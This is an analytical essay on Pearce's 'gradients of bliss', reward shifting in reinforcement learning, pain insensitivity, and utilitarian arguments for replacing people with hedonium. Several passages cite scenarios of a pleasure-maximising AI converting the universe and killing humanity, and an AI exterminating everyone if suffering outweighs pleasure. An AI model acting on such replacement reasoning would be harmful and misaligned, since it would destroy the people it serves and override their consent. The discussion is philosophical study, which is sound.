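The psychologist Daniel Gilbert warned that anyone offered a pill for permanent happiness should run away from it, because emotion is a compass and a compass "perpetually stuck on north is worthless". Pearce responds in BLTC's *Life in the Far North*, an essay on one of his websites. He agrees that a stuck compass is useless but denies that lifelong happiness would stop emotion from guiding us. People with severe chronic depression are always unhappy, yet some of their days are less terrible than others. "Hyperthymic" people, who are cheerful by temperament almost all the time, also have better and worse days, and their favourite activities make them happier still. Differences in mood guide both groups, even though depressed people are mostly below hedonic zero and hyperthymic people are mostly above it.

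The idea is much older than Pearce's programme. In a passage Pearce quotes from the *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), David Hume asked why animals need pain when hunger or weariness could be felt as "a diminution of pleasure" instead.

In information theory, a signal that takes its i-th value with probability p_i carries an average of −Σ p_i log₂ p_i bits per reading. A mood with three equally likely levels therefore carries log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58, whether the levels are −5, 0 and +5 or 90, 95 and 100. A mood that stays at one level carries zero bits, however pleasant or unpleasant that level is.

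Pearce uses humour as an illustration. In 1998 neuroscientists at the University of California found a small region of the brain where electrical stimulation makes everything seem hilarious. Someone stuck in that state could not tell a good joke from a bad one, but someone whose sense of humour started from a higher level could laugh at everything and still prefer the better joke.

The calculation covers only the information in the mood. A person whose mood never varied could still see, remember and reason, and these processes carry information too. Pearce can conclude that she could not choose or look after herself only if he also assumes that a mind has to use its feelings to guide its actions.

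### Adding the same amount to every reward

Reinforcement learning illustrates the effect of raising a whole scale of good and bad. In this branch of AI, a program, or "agent", tries actions, receives a number as its reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward. Suppose a delivery robot scores −5 for taking a blocked street, 0 for a slow one and +5 for a fast one. Adding 95 to each score gives 90, 95 and 100, and the robot still prefers the fast street by the same margin. If every street scores 100, the robot has no reason to prefer any of them, however long it trains.

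Adding a constant also preserves choices between risks. A street that is equally likely to be blocked or fast scores 0 on average, the same as the slow street, and after the addition both average 95. A conversion that kept only the order, such as 90 for blocked, 99 for slow and 100 for fast, would make the robot more cautious, because the risky street would still average 95 while the slow one scored 99. For people on gradients of bliss to take the same everyday risks as before, the editing would have to preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between moods as well as their order.

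In tasks that never end, the agent usually gives later rewards less weight. If R₁ is its next reward and R₂ the one after that, it tries to maximise R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. This γ is a setting of the algorithm and doesn't imply that future people matter less. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the total by c + γc + γ²c + …, which equals c/(1 − γ). With c = 95 and γ = 0.99, that is 9,500. The agent gets this extra 9,500 whatever it does, so the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, stays the same.

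However, learning that policy can become much harder. In *Reward Centering* (2024), Naik, Wan and colleagues describe an agent that moves round a loop of three states and earns a reward of 3 on one of the steps. At γ = 0.99, the values of the three states are about 101, 99 and 100. The agent needs only the differences to choose, but it also has to learn the shared baseline of about 100, and a 2 per cent error in a single estimate is enough to hide the gap between the best state and the worst. When Naik and colleagues added a constant to every reward, standard algorithms performed much worse. The constant did no harm once they used centring, which subtracts a running average of the rewards from each new one. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that centring also removes the damage in larger systems, which use neural networks to estimate the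 values.

If the delivery robot meets its three kinds of street equally often, its average reward after the addition is 95. Centring subtracts this average, which restores the original scores of −5, 0 and +5. A mind on gradients of bliss might also learn best by comparing each mood with its usual one. That would be harmless if the comparison were only a step in its calculations, but if the mind felt the result of the comparison instead of the mood itself, raising the scale would not have made it feel any better.

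### When the agent decides how long the task lasts

The argument that the best policy stays the same works only if an agent receives the extra reward for equally long under every policy. Suppose a repair robot can either finish a job at once, for a single reward of +5, and then switch off, or waste ten steps at −5 each before finishing. Without discounting, finishing at once is worth 5 and wasting time is worth −45. If 95 is added to every reward, finishing at once is worth 100, but wasting time is worth 10 × 90 + 100, or 1,000, so the robot now earns more by delaying.

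Adding 95 per step would not change the robot's best choice if the ten steps it spent switched off also rose from 0 to 95. Finishing at once would then be worth 1,050, still 50 more than dawdling. But people who have died cannot receive extra happiness, so raising everyone's mood changes how living compares with dying.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a more general result about an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent receives nothing more, and show that the agent treats death as a state with a reward of 0 for ever. If its rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive value, it avoids any action certain to kill it at once. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards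 from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can therefore make a self-preserving agent suicidal. No computer could run this agent, and they warn that real agents may behave differently.

Pearce would welcome the effect on people, since he expects greater happiness to strengthen their love of life. The mountaineer who climbs less after editing is an example. But the theorem also exposes a weakness in his argument against constant bliss. An agent that scores 100 at every moment of its life and 0 once it is dead is indifferent between any two lives of equal length. It still has a reason to avoid danger and repair itself even though its pleasure never varies, because without discounting, the value of a life is 100 times its length.

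A mind kept at constant maximum pleasure could not learn from how it feels, because nothing short of death would lower its pleasure. It could still keep itself alive if it knew the dangers in advance or could work them out from something other than its rewards.

### What the self-stimulating rats were doing

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to receive an electric current in certain parts of their brains. Pearce describes the procedure in HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism*. The experimenter implants a thin wire in the rat's brain and gives the animal a lever. Each press delivers a current, typically below 0.0005 amperes, for less than a second. When the wire is in one of the most rewarding areas, a rat may press up to 10,000 times an hour and continue for a whole day and night without rest. Stimulating most other parts of the brain has no effect on motivation, and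 in some areas rats will work hard to avoid the current. In his interview with Joy, Pearce adds that rats that have not eaten for days will cross an electrified grid to stimulate themselves but not to reach food.

Pearce thinks that self-stimulation is incompatible with intelligence because it is uniformly rewarding. But each pulse these rats received ended within a second, and they had to press again for another, so their reward varied sharply with whether they pressed. They learned what the lever did and crossed a painful obstacle to reach it. For the rats that neglected themselves to death, the reward still varied but was no longer related to what their bodies needed. To test Pearce's claim directly, an experimenter would have to supply the current continuously, whatever the rat did.

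It is also unclear how well the rate of pressing measures pleasure. Pearce notes that some researchers think the brain's main dopamine pathway produces "wanting", while pleasure itself depends more on opioid receptors. Brian Tomasik, who writes the website Reducing Suffering, gives the example of a monkey that has learned to expect juice after a tone. Its dopamine rises at the tone, although the pleasure presumably comes with the juice.

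Experiments with drugs suggest the same thing. In Pearce's account, rats and monkeys with unlimited cocaine do almost nothing except take it, lose up to 40 per cent of their weight and die within a month. With unlimited heroin, they keep taking the drug but still eat and sleep. Cocaine acts strongly on dopamine and heroin on opioid receptors, so excessive wanting may be more dangerous than steady pleasure. The comparison is rough, because each drug affects both systems, but it gives some reason to think an animal could feel good for a long time and still look after itself.

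The current's lasting appeal also weakens a common objection to hedonium, that endless bliss would become boring.

### A woman who hardly feels pain

Jo Cameron is a better example of the kind of mind Pearce wants, since he describes her as "innately but not uniformly happy". Habib, Okorokov and colleagues reported her case, without naming her, in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (2019). At 65 she needed a new hip, but the worn joint did not hurt. At 66 she had a bone removed from the base of her thumb, which is normally very painful, but she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol once the anaesthetic had worn off. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

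Habib and colleagues traced her condition to two genetic changes that affect FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. One change is a common variant that makes the enzyme less active. The other is a rare deletion of about 8,000 letters of DNA in a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. Cameron's blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide than the average for four other people, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son has the deletion without the common variant and is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter lack the deletion and seem to feel pain normally.

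To investigate how the deletion works, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, made a similar deletion in human kidney cells, and the FAAH gene's output fell by about half. They found that FAAH-OUT normally helps keep FAAH switched on, partly by preventing chemical tags from silencing it. When they compared skin cells from Cameron with skin cells from four other women, more than 1,100 genes differed at least twofold in activity. One of them, BDNF, was about ten times as active in Cameron's cells. Since BDNF has antidepressant effects, it may contribute to her good mood, though skin cells from one woman are weak evidence about her brain.

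FAAH and FAAH-OUT are both on Pearce's list of genes to edit. Copying Cameron's condition has proved difficult so far. Drug developers have worked on FAAH blockers for two decades, but Mikaeili and colleagues report that none has successfully reached the clinic. One caused a fatal brain condition in a trial, which later research attributed to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

Cameron's insensitivity has also harmed her. She has often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her flesh burning. She has scars on her arms and hands, she once broke her wrist without pain, and arthritis deformed her right thumb and wore out her hip without hurting. She frequently forgets words mid-sentence, though this may have nothing to do with the lack of pain. But her wounds heal quickly, and Habib and colleagues describe her as fit, active, happy and optimistic.

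Her case shows that someone can live well with very little pain or anxiety, but also that injuries go unnoticed when a warning disappears and nothing replaces it. Pearce would replace it with a drop in pleasure. It is not yet known whether that would make someone take her hand off a hot stove in time. Brand's leprosy patients ignored painless warnings from pressure sensors, but those warnings were neutral signals rather than drops in pleasure.

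### Whether a dip in bliss would feel bad

A programmer can raise a robot's worst score from −5 to 90 by changing one line of code, and the robot can behave in the same way with every reward above zero. Raising a person's worst feeling is different, because a reward in an algorithm is only a number that the program is designed to increase, and the program need not feel anything. The robot example therefore does not show that an injured person could feel good and still behave in the same way.

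Tomasik doubts that she could. As a functionalist, he thinks a feeling depends on what it does in the mind. He argues that if the mind still works in exactly the same way, raising all the numbers doesn't change the feelings.

He quotes Len Schubert, who imagines trying to build a robot that learns only through pleasure. A robot that enjoys nursing an injured leg will try to get injured, and one that enjoys escaping injury will look for danger. The designer could instead move the whole scale up, so that an injury is only less pleasant than health. But if the injured robot still yells for help as it did before, it is hard to believe that its pain has gone.

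Centring makes this worry more concrete. If feelings followed the centred scores, someone who dropped from 95 to 90 would feel exactly as bad as someone who drops from 0 to −5 today. There is some evidence that human feelings are not purely relative. A few people are severely depressed all their lives, and others are always cheerful. If each person felt only departures from her own average, they would all feel equally good on the whole. Tomasik also says that someone locked in a single state of enjoyment for a long time would obviously be happy. He points out that people with different set-points differ in how their minds work, but their high-level abilities are similar, and most can hold a job.

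Tomasik offers several reasons why animals feel both pleasure and pain, though he says he remains very confused about the subject. One is that it takes less effort to keep an animal away from fire by making fire painful than by making everything else more pleasant. The same reasoning could explain why the brain seems to handle reward and punishment separately. Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so a single system would have to fire constantly in neutral moments so that its rate could drop in response to punishment. Two systems can stay almost silent until something good or bad happens. This is consistent with studies of crickets, in which the chemical octopamine helps the insects learn from rewards and dopamine helps them learn from punishments.

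If pain comes from a separate system, a fall in pleasure need not cause it. This is probably the best reason to think Pearce's gradients are possible. An engineer who didn't have to save energy as evolution did could leave out the pain system and run the pleasure system at a high rate.

Pain might still be more effective for learning. Early experiments found that rats learned to choose between two options faster from punishment alone than from reward alone. A likely explanation, which Tomasik relays, is that with only two options, learning that one choice was wrong also reveals the right one, whereas a success might be luck. A study of people sorting things into four categories found no difference between positive and negative feedback. If the explanation is correct, punishment worked better because it carried more information, and a drop in pleasure from 100 to 90 could carry just as much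 without hurting.

Tomasik concludes that a working civilisation could probably reduce suffering dramatically but not eliminate it, because some systems will always have to respond to bad news much as animals in pain do. Pearce is more hopeful. In a HedWeb posting (2026), he says that lovemaking has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout. The example shows that a less pleasant moment need not be unpleasant. It is less helpful for understanding emergencies, because people don't rely on those dips to make them escape danger.

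Under Gloor's tranquilism, however, the dip from 100 to 90 makes a person worse off only if she craves a return to 100. Gradients that worked through craving would therefore be worse than constant bliss, which contains no craving. But gradients may not need craving. Tomasik observes that someone can be motivated to keep eating breakfast while feeling content the whole time.

### Blissful matter and unfeeling caretakers

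Even if every thinking mind needs gradients of pleasure, hedonium would not need to think, because machines that feel nothing could build it, supply it with energy and repair it. Pearce accepts that something like this is possible. In *Life in the Far North* he writes that smart machines and neural implants could in principle replace the signals that dips in mood now provide, and that a compass is redundant once you have reached your destination. In 2026 he called handing everything to unfeeling AI "one option for the future", though a more radical one than the programme he recommends.

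Pearce's view that digital computers feel nothing makes this option easier to defend, because he can point to the chess program Stockfish, which beats every human player. Stockfish needs varying numbers to tell a good position from a bad one, but on Pearce's view none of those numbers is a feeling. A system that processes information therefore needs variation somewhere, but not necessarily in its pleasure.

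Pearce has also argued that gradients of bliss can last because they allow "universe maintenance", whereas evolution would presumably work against any tendency to enjoy constant orgasm. This argument holds for creatures that have to feed and reproduce. Hedonium maintained by machines would do neither, so selection would act on the machines and their designs instead.

One of Pearce's 2026 postings includes a small-scale version of this arrangement. He asked several AI chatbots how one might grow clusters of nerve cells like those of the dorsal anterior insula, a part of the brain that seems to produce the bliss some people feel just before an epileptic seizure. He quotes a 2022 case report in which doctors produced the same ecstatic state by stimulating this region in a patient who did not have that kind of epilepsy. If a cluster of such cells could feel anything without the rest of a brain,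 it would be blissful matter kept alive by an incubator that feels nothing. That is a large assumption, especially for Pearce, who stresses how hard it is to explain why even a whole brain has a unified mind.

The caretakers would use energy that could otherwise produce pleasure. Let h be the pleasure that hedonium yields per unit of energy, g the pleasure that thinking minds yield per unit, and m the share of energy that the caretakers use. Hedonium then produces more pleasure in total if (1 − m)h is greater than g. In an invented example where h is 10 and g is 2, hedonium produces more as long as the caretakers use less than 80 per cent of the energy. If intense pleasure turned out to need most of the processes that thought needs, h and g would be close together, and thinking minds would produce more pleasure even if the caretakers used a much smaller share.

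A harder problem is detecting whether the pleasure has stopped. Matter that cannot think cannot report that its bliss has faded or turned into pain, and unfeeling machines could check only the physical signs they were designed to measure. A few inspectors who can feel might solve this, perhaps by linking their brains to samples of the material. They would need varying pleasure, because someone already at a constant maximum could not detect any difference.

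The information argument therefore gives a good reason to keep some minds on gradients of bliss, but a few such minds could look after a very large amount of hedonium. Pearce needs a different argument, about the value of unvarying bliss, to show that most of the universe's pleasure should belong to minds that think.

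## Whether existing persons may be replaced

If machines without feelings can maintain hedonium, no one needs to stay alive to look after it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that maximises pleasure by converting the accessible universe into hedonium. Simulating human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die". In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2014) quotes the passage and says he had reached the same conclusion some years earlier through his own thought experiment. If classical utilitarianism is true, the AI would have acted rightly, but neither man wants this outcome, and Bostrom would rather set aside a preserve for humanity.

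### The replacement argument

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before anyone wrote about hedonium. According to Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), Dale Jamieson described a "Replacement Argument" against total utilitarianism in 1984. According to this argument, total utilitarians have no grounds to object if someone painlessly kills the whole population and creates new people who are just as happy. When the replacement is hedonium or other happier beings, the argument has three premises.

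1. One outcome is better than another if it contains a larger total of pleasure minus pain, whoever feels it.
2. One ought to bring about the best outcome available.
3. In some situations, the way to bring about the best outcome is to kill everyone painlessly and put hedonium or happier beings in their place.

Therefore, in those situations, one ought to kill everyone.

Suppose ten people live on an island that has food for only ten. They average 5 units of pleasure each per year and have 40 years left, which comes to 2,000 units in total. Someone could kill them painlessly in their sleep and replace them with ten newly created people, who would average 6 units each per year for the same 40 years, or 2,400 in total. On the total view, the islanders' loss counts in full, but the newcomers' greater pleasure outweighs it.

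If the island had food for 20, it would be better on the total view to keep the first ten and add the others, for a total of 4,400 units. Replacement is an improvement only when the two groups compete for the same resources. People and hedonium always do, because any energy that keeps a person alive could run hedonium instead.

Premise 1 is false on a person-affecting view. On this view, the newcomers' pleasure doesn't count in the plan's favour, because they will exist only if the killer goes ahead. The plan is terrible for the islanders and better for nobody who would exist without it.

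People who hold this view often defend it by saying that nobody is better off for having come into existence. Ingmar Persson disagrees. He argues that people who never exist are merely possible beings for whom non-existence is worse than a good life. If he is right, the killer benefits the newcomers, and it is harder to explain why their gain should count for nothing. Bykvist and Campbell (2020) object in *Persson's merely possible persons* that his argument, as stated, has false premises and is invalid.

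Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, associate the person-affecting view with Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". They point out that a strict version gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. It also gives those generations little protection against replacement. If our decision to create happier beings changes which humans are born later, the later humans who lose out cannot say that we made them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

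Most people would therefore prefer a weaker version that gives existing people extra weight but still counts new ones. On the island, any weight above 1.2 would forbid the killing. In the earlier example, where a unit of energy yielded 2 units of pleasure in human lives and 1,000 in hedonium, the weight would have to exceed 500 to forbid conversion. Only the strict version forbids conversion however efficient hedonium becomes.

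### What the islanders could say

The islanders could complain that the killer treats them as containers. One can pour honey from a cracked jar into a better one and lose nothing that matters, and under premise 1, pleasure is much the same. But a widow doesn't regard a happier stranger as a replacement for her husband. A hedonist can say that such attachments are useful because they make people happy, but not that the widow is right about what she has lost, since hedonism implies that her husband mattered only for the feelings he had and caused.

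The people replaced could also complain that they get nothing in return. A patient who puts up with a painful operation enjoys her health afterwards, whereas the dead enjoy none of the newcomers' pleasure. Classical utilitarians answer that people are often morally required to give things up for others, as when taxpayers fund a stranger's treatment. This answer is weak here, because taxpayers keep most of what they have and might need the hospital themselves one day.

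Finally, nobody asked the islanders for their consent. If all ten were convinced utilitarians who had agreed to be replaced, their deaths would still be sad but much less horrifying, even though the totals would be the same. Now suppose that nine agree and one refuses. If she dies in her sleep without knowing that the plan is going ahead, her refusal makes no difference to the total, so a hedonist has no basic reason to respect it. Anyone who thinks her refusal should protect her has to reject premise 2, because adding more goods to premise 1 would still allow a large enough gain to outweigh it.

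### Rules against killing, and replacement without killing

Many utilitarians reply that a good utilitarian would never seriously consider such a plan. Like Rawlette, indirect utilitarians such as R. M. Hare want people to follow ordinary moral rules, but still judge whether an act is right by its effect on total wellbeing.

Knutsson finds this reply inadequate because the killing would still be right by the utilitarian's own test, even if she had trained herself never to do it. He adds that it might be best for somebody, perhaps a president or a corporate leader, to be prepared to kill everyone when enough wellbeing was at stake. And if utilitarians should ever calculate instead of following rules, they should surely do so when the stakes are enormous.

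Utilitarians also have tactical reasons to leave people alone. Knutsson notes that utilitarians of every kind can achieve more by compromising with people who have other values. Such compromise protects people well while they are powerful enough to help or resist, but a civilisation able to make hedonium might no longer need to bargain with anyone.

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, supports replacing humans without killing them. He thinks that once we can design artificial creatures that would live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote our resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. If each were half the size of the one before, eight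 billion people would dwindle to one after 33 generations, or about 1,000 years. The last humans need not be lonely, because they would have artificial descendants for company.

Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be made with every morally relevant feature of ours, including joy, love and creativity, but without our diseases and vices. He then argues from a duty that most people accept, which is not to harm future generations greatly for a small gain of our own, even if our choice also affects who is born. He sees no good reason to accept this duty but deny that we should greatly benefit future generations at a small loss to ourselves.

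If our choice determines who will exist, we cannot raise or lower the wellbeing of any particular future person. We can only choose between a better-off population and a worse-off one, so a duty not to choose the worse-off population is also a duty to choose the better-off one. This undermines the reply that making people worse off is wrong in a way that failing to make them better off is not. It is a strong argument against anyone who rejects the total view but still wants to protect the climate for future generations.

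Pearce's programme offers an alternative, since edited humans could have much better lives without dying out. Shiller replies to this kind of proposal that our bodies are hard to fix, so designing new creatures from scratch would probably be simpler. Even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. But if Pearce is right that digital computers feel nothing, computer-based successors would not have good lives. Shiller grants that we can reasonably doubt whether we could create artificial minds, or know that we had. He calls this a precarious defence for anyone who hates his conclusion, because a better understanding of minds could remove the doubt.

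Although Shiller argues for replacing humanity, he doesn't argue for replacing it with hedonium. He accepts that something of value would be lost if we used all of Earth's resources for identical creatures, however good their lives were, and he would allow a token number of humans to remain for the sake of diversity. He also says nobody should be barred from having natural children. If enough people kept having them, humanity would never die out completely.

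A classical utilitarian could still use his method by launching the probes, converting everything outside the human world and waiting for people to die out by choice. The shrinking population would need only a tiny part of the energy the probes could reach. But if she could kill everyone secretly and without risk, even that energy would be a reason to do it, because using it for hedonium immediately would produce more pleasure.

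### Utility monsters

In 1974 Nozick described "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice by other people than those people lose. If a loaf of bread gives a person 1 unit of wellbeing and the monster 100, a utilitarian should give the monster the loaf. The same calculation applies to the next loaf, and perhaps to every loaf after that, so utilitarianism seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Derek Parfit thought it hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life, but he noted that a large enough population, which is easy to imagine, could have a similar effect.

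Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could make the utility monster thought experiment real. They find "monster" insulting and prefer "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving wellbeing from resources. They list nine ways digital minds could qualify. Software can be copied much faster than people can have children. A digital mind might also need far less energy. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Designers could also remove boredom and pain, or create pleasures more intense than any human brain can feel. If wellbeing consists in satisfying preferences, they could create minds that want only something trivial, such as for the universe to contain at least 14 stars.

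All this assumes that a suitably designed computer can be conscious. If it can, the problem extends well beyond utilitarianism. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income, and digital minds qualify on the same terms as people. If they multiply quickly, an equal payment would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. Giving the money to whoever would benefit most would be no better for humans, because the same amount might buy a digital mind a year of life but a human only a day.

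A strict person-affecting view gives us no reason to create digital super-beneficiaries, but once they exist, their interests count as those of existing persons. Speed strengthens their claim to resources, because more hardware might let a digital mind live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and this would benefit someone who already existed. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on a simple utilitarian view, everything should then go to the super-beneficiaries, and humanity should perish if it is no longer useful.

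Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that humans have a reason not to create beings with stronger claims than their own. Such restraint would work only if everyone exercised it. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have often used arguments for favouring their own group to justify oppression. Someone who wants to put humans first should be able to explain how that preference differs from racial supremacy.

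It is less clear that hedonium would have such claims. A digital person who wants to go on living loses something she cares about if her power is cut off, whereas hedonium without thoughts or wishes would lose only pleasure. This difference doesn't matter to a hedonist, but someone who thinks that only beings with wishes can have claims on us could hold that we owe a great deal to digital people and nothing to hedonium.

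### The bliss that "wouldn't be me"

Pearce thinks utilitronium leaves almost everyone cold partly because they expect to lose themselves. They feel that if their matter and energy were converted into undifferentiated bliss, the bliss "wouldn't be me". By contrast, even a drastic rise in a person's hedonic set-point seems to preserve most of her values, memories and preferences. Pearce adds that people rarely complain of losing their sense of identity during an orgasm. But that sense soon returns, so enjoying a brief loss of self doesn't show that a person would accept a permanent one.

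Pearce makes these remarks in an essay that his collection *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017) dates to 2013. In that essay, he already doubts that the idea of an enduring self is coherent. *One for All and All for One* (2019) goes further and calls enduring selves a myth. Pearce distinguishes three views. Closed individualism is the common-sense belief that each of us is one subject from birth to death. Open individualism holds that there is only one subject, who is everybody. Empty individualism, which he accepts, holds that every subject is fleeting. *Ontological Qualia* (2015) describes an empty individualist as someone who believes that she exists only as a "time-slice".

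Pearce supports this partly by noting that a typical brain protein has a half-life of 12 to 14 days. At that rate, fewer than one in ten million of today's protein molecules would remain after a year. A closed individualist can reply that a person is a lasting pattern, not a particular set of molecules. Pearce applies his view even to himself, calling the past David Pearces who wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative* his "namesakes" and suggesting that it might be less misleading to number the successive David Pearces than to give them all one name.

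If empty individualism is true, nobody would survive being turned into hedonium, but nobody would survive a change in set-point or even a single day either. Pearce's observation can still explain why people recoil from hedonium, since most believe in lasting selves, but on his view they are mistaken about what they would lose.

Parfit's account of persons retains more of the contrast. *Can you be selfish without a self?* quotes his comparison of persons to nations. France exists, but not as something separate from its citizens and territory. Similarly, once we know how much of someone's memory and character has carried over, there may be no further fact about whether she has survived. Someone who cares about this continuity can prefer a raised set-point, which preserves a lot of it, to hedonium, which preserves none.

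On this account, survival is a matter of degree. A woman might raise her mood slightly every year and let a few memories go each time. After 1,000 steps she could be hedonium, although no single step changed her more than ordinary forgetting does. If continuity matters, she has lost nearly everything, but no one killed her at any particular moment.

Pearce can't easily adopt this defence because, as he sees it, nothing would matter without pleasant or unpleasant feeling. Continuity could then matter only through its effects on how someone feels. That view fits his remark that archaic humans should be "reprogrammed or retired" better than it fits his reassurances about personal identity.

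The recoil might also fade if more people came to share Pearce's doubts. Parfit said that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his mind about the self. *So It Goes* reports that he thought giving up his earlier beliefs about the self should weaken the fear of distant death. Giving them up would presumably weaken the fear of conversion too.

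Pearce thinks a theory of the self matters because of how believing it affects people. He considers empty individualism true but expects that believing it would make people irresponsible. His ethical sympathies lie with open individualism, because people who believed that they were the pig in a factory farm would stop eating bacon. But open individualism would remove one of the strongest objections to replacement. If there is only one subject, the islanders and the newcomers are the same person, so the person who loses the 2,000 units also gains the 2,400.

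### The world-destruction argument

Negative utilitarians have long faced a similar charge, that their theory requires anyone who can painlessly kill all sentient beings to do so. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it in 1955 as a problem for his own view, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. Knutsson argues that some philosophers are mistaken to treat it as a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism. He collects five cases, two against negative utilitarianism and three against the classical theory.

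| Case | Situation | Theory that makes the killing right |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Someone can painlessly kill every human or sentient being on Earth | Negative |
| Paradise with Suffering | The world is a paradise but would still contain some mild suffering | Negative |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | If life continues, future suffering will exceed future happiness | Classical |
| Suboptimal Earth | Someone can replace everyone with beings who have slightly more wellbeing in total | Classical |
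| Suboptimal Paradise | The world is a paradise without suffering, but its replacement would be slightly happier | Classical |

BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument*, a 2005 essay by Pearce, varies the third case slightly. The world's pleasures and pains exactly balance until one more pinprick tips the total below zero. A classical utilitarian with the power to end the world should then apparently do so. Häggström raises the possibility that an AI discovers that every sentient life contains more suffering than pleasure. The best possible total would then be zero, and the AI would exterminate everyone to reach it. He doesn't rule this out, because we might have evolved to overestimate our happiness. If hedonium is possible, however, a classical utilitarian could aim for a total above zero.

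Knutsson finds the cases against classical utilitarianism more objectionable. His main reason is that killing often seems easier to justify when it prevents something worse, as when someone puts down an injured animal or shoots a person who is about to commit murder. Creating happier beings does not seem to him a good enough reason to kill anyone.

Knutsson's examples fit a single killing better than the end of the world. The injured animal benefits from its own death, and the would-be murderer is a threat to others. Most of the people who would die in Elimination are neither in agony nor dangerous. Negative utilitarians would be killing happy bystanders to spare other beings pain, so they also have to explain why the victims should die for a benefit they will never receive. Knutsson's judgement is probably influenced by his belief that no experience is better than neutral. When he thinks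 about his own greatest successes, he finds mainly relief. Someone who believes in positive pleasure has more reason to think that the classical utilitarian at least gets something valuable in exchange.

Knutsson also argues that the end of life on Earth would not be much of a loss, because so many animals have terrible lives. He cites two experts who rated the welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7, but disagreed about chickens raised for meat, giving them 3 and −8. If most lives are bad and will stay bad, a classical utilitarian would also have a reason to end them.

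The classical utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö makes replacement sound more attractive. He has written that if wiser and happier beings could take our place, we should step down, and he imagines a sky in which every light is a blissful robot. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual change in mind, but asks why we shouldn't also step down to spare future victims of torture.

In practice, both theories usually advise against killing everyone. Pearce points out that wild animals need human help, and Knutsson notes that creatures that suffer could evolve again even if all life on Earth ended. Knutsson also doubts that nuclear war would kill every human, and he thinks that using pathogens to do it would be extremely difficult. He considers advanced AI one of the more feasible ways to cause human extinction, but such an AI might spread through space and create vast numbers of new sentient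 beings. For a negative utilitarian, that could be far worse than leaving humanity alone. It could be exactly what a classical utilitarian wants if the new beings are happy, but an error could destroy the happy future or fill it with suffering, so her theory favours caution until she is confident of what the AI will do.

Knutsson makes a good case that classical utilitarians cannot use world destruction to show that their theory is better. This does little to defend negative utilitarianism, since people outside both camps may reject both theories for the same reason. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) responds by revising negative utilitarianism to base its theory of value on needs instead of pleasure and pain, so that it no longer requires the end of all sentient life.

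Adding other goods to pleasure would not be enough to rule out replacement. Knutsson describes a theory that values beauty as well as wellbeing and also requires people to be courageous. Its followers might still have to kill everyone if they could do so courageously and replace our world with a happier and more beautiful one.

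## Whether pleasure is the only thing worth making

People would disagree about how to use even a lifeless galaxy, where there is nobody to replace. A hedonist would fill it with whatever yields the most pleasure, while someone who believes in other goods would want at least part of it to contain friends, discoveries or music.

### One happy moment on a loop

At present, anyone who wants more pleasure in the world has to improve the lives of people or animals, because as far as we know only they feel it. A civilisation that could simulate minds would have other options. It could simulate a man about to propose to his girlfriend, let him hear her say yes, and then return him to the moment before he asked. He would feel one of the great joys of a human life over and over, without anyone having to simulate the years in which the couple met and fell in love.

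Simulating people who know one another might also waste computing power. If each of 1,000 simulated people keeps a mental picture of the other 999, the computer has to maintain 999,000 pictures. If the people were simulated in isolation, it would have none to maintain, and a designer who controls their moods could make them just as happy. The most efficient pleasure might not even belong to a person. If it turned out to be a butterfly's delight in sipping nectar, the best universe for a classical utilitarian would consist of that one experience, copied as many times as the available energy allowed.

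Many people who like the thought of a universe full of happy lives would hate to see it filled with the pleasure a butterfly might feel when sipping nectar. Their reaction supports an argument against hedonism.

1. If copying the butterfly's sip were the way to produce the most pleasure, a universe of full and happy lives would still be better, even with less pleasure in it.
2. If pleasure were the only thing good in itself, the universe with the most pleasure would be the best.

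Therefore, pleasure is not the only thing good in itself.

The argument only needs the case to be possible, so a hedonist can't answer it by saying that the case will never arise. This holds even if pleasure requires consciousness, and consciousness requires beliefs, plans and a sense of one's own past, so that the most efficient pleasure comes in lives much like ours. Similarly, an economist who claims that GDP is what ultimately matters might be asked about a country whose GDP rises while its people become more miserable. She can answer that no such country exists, but if she also admits that its growth would be worthless, she cares about something other than GDP.

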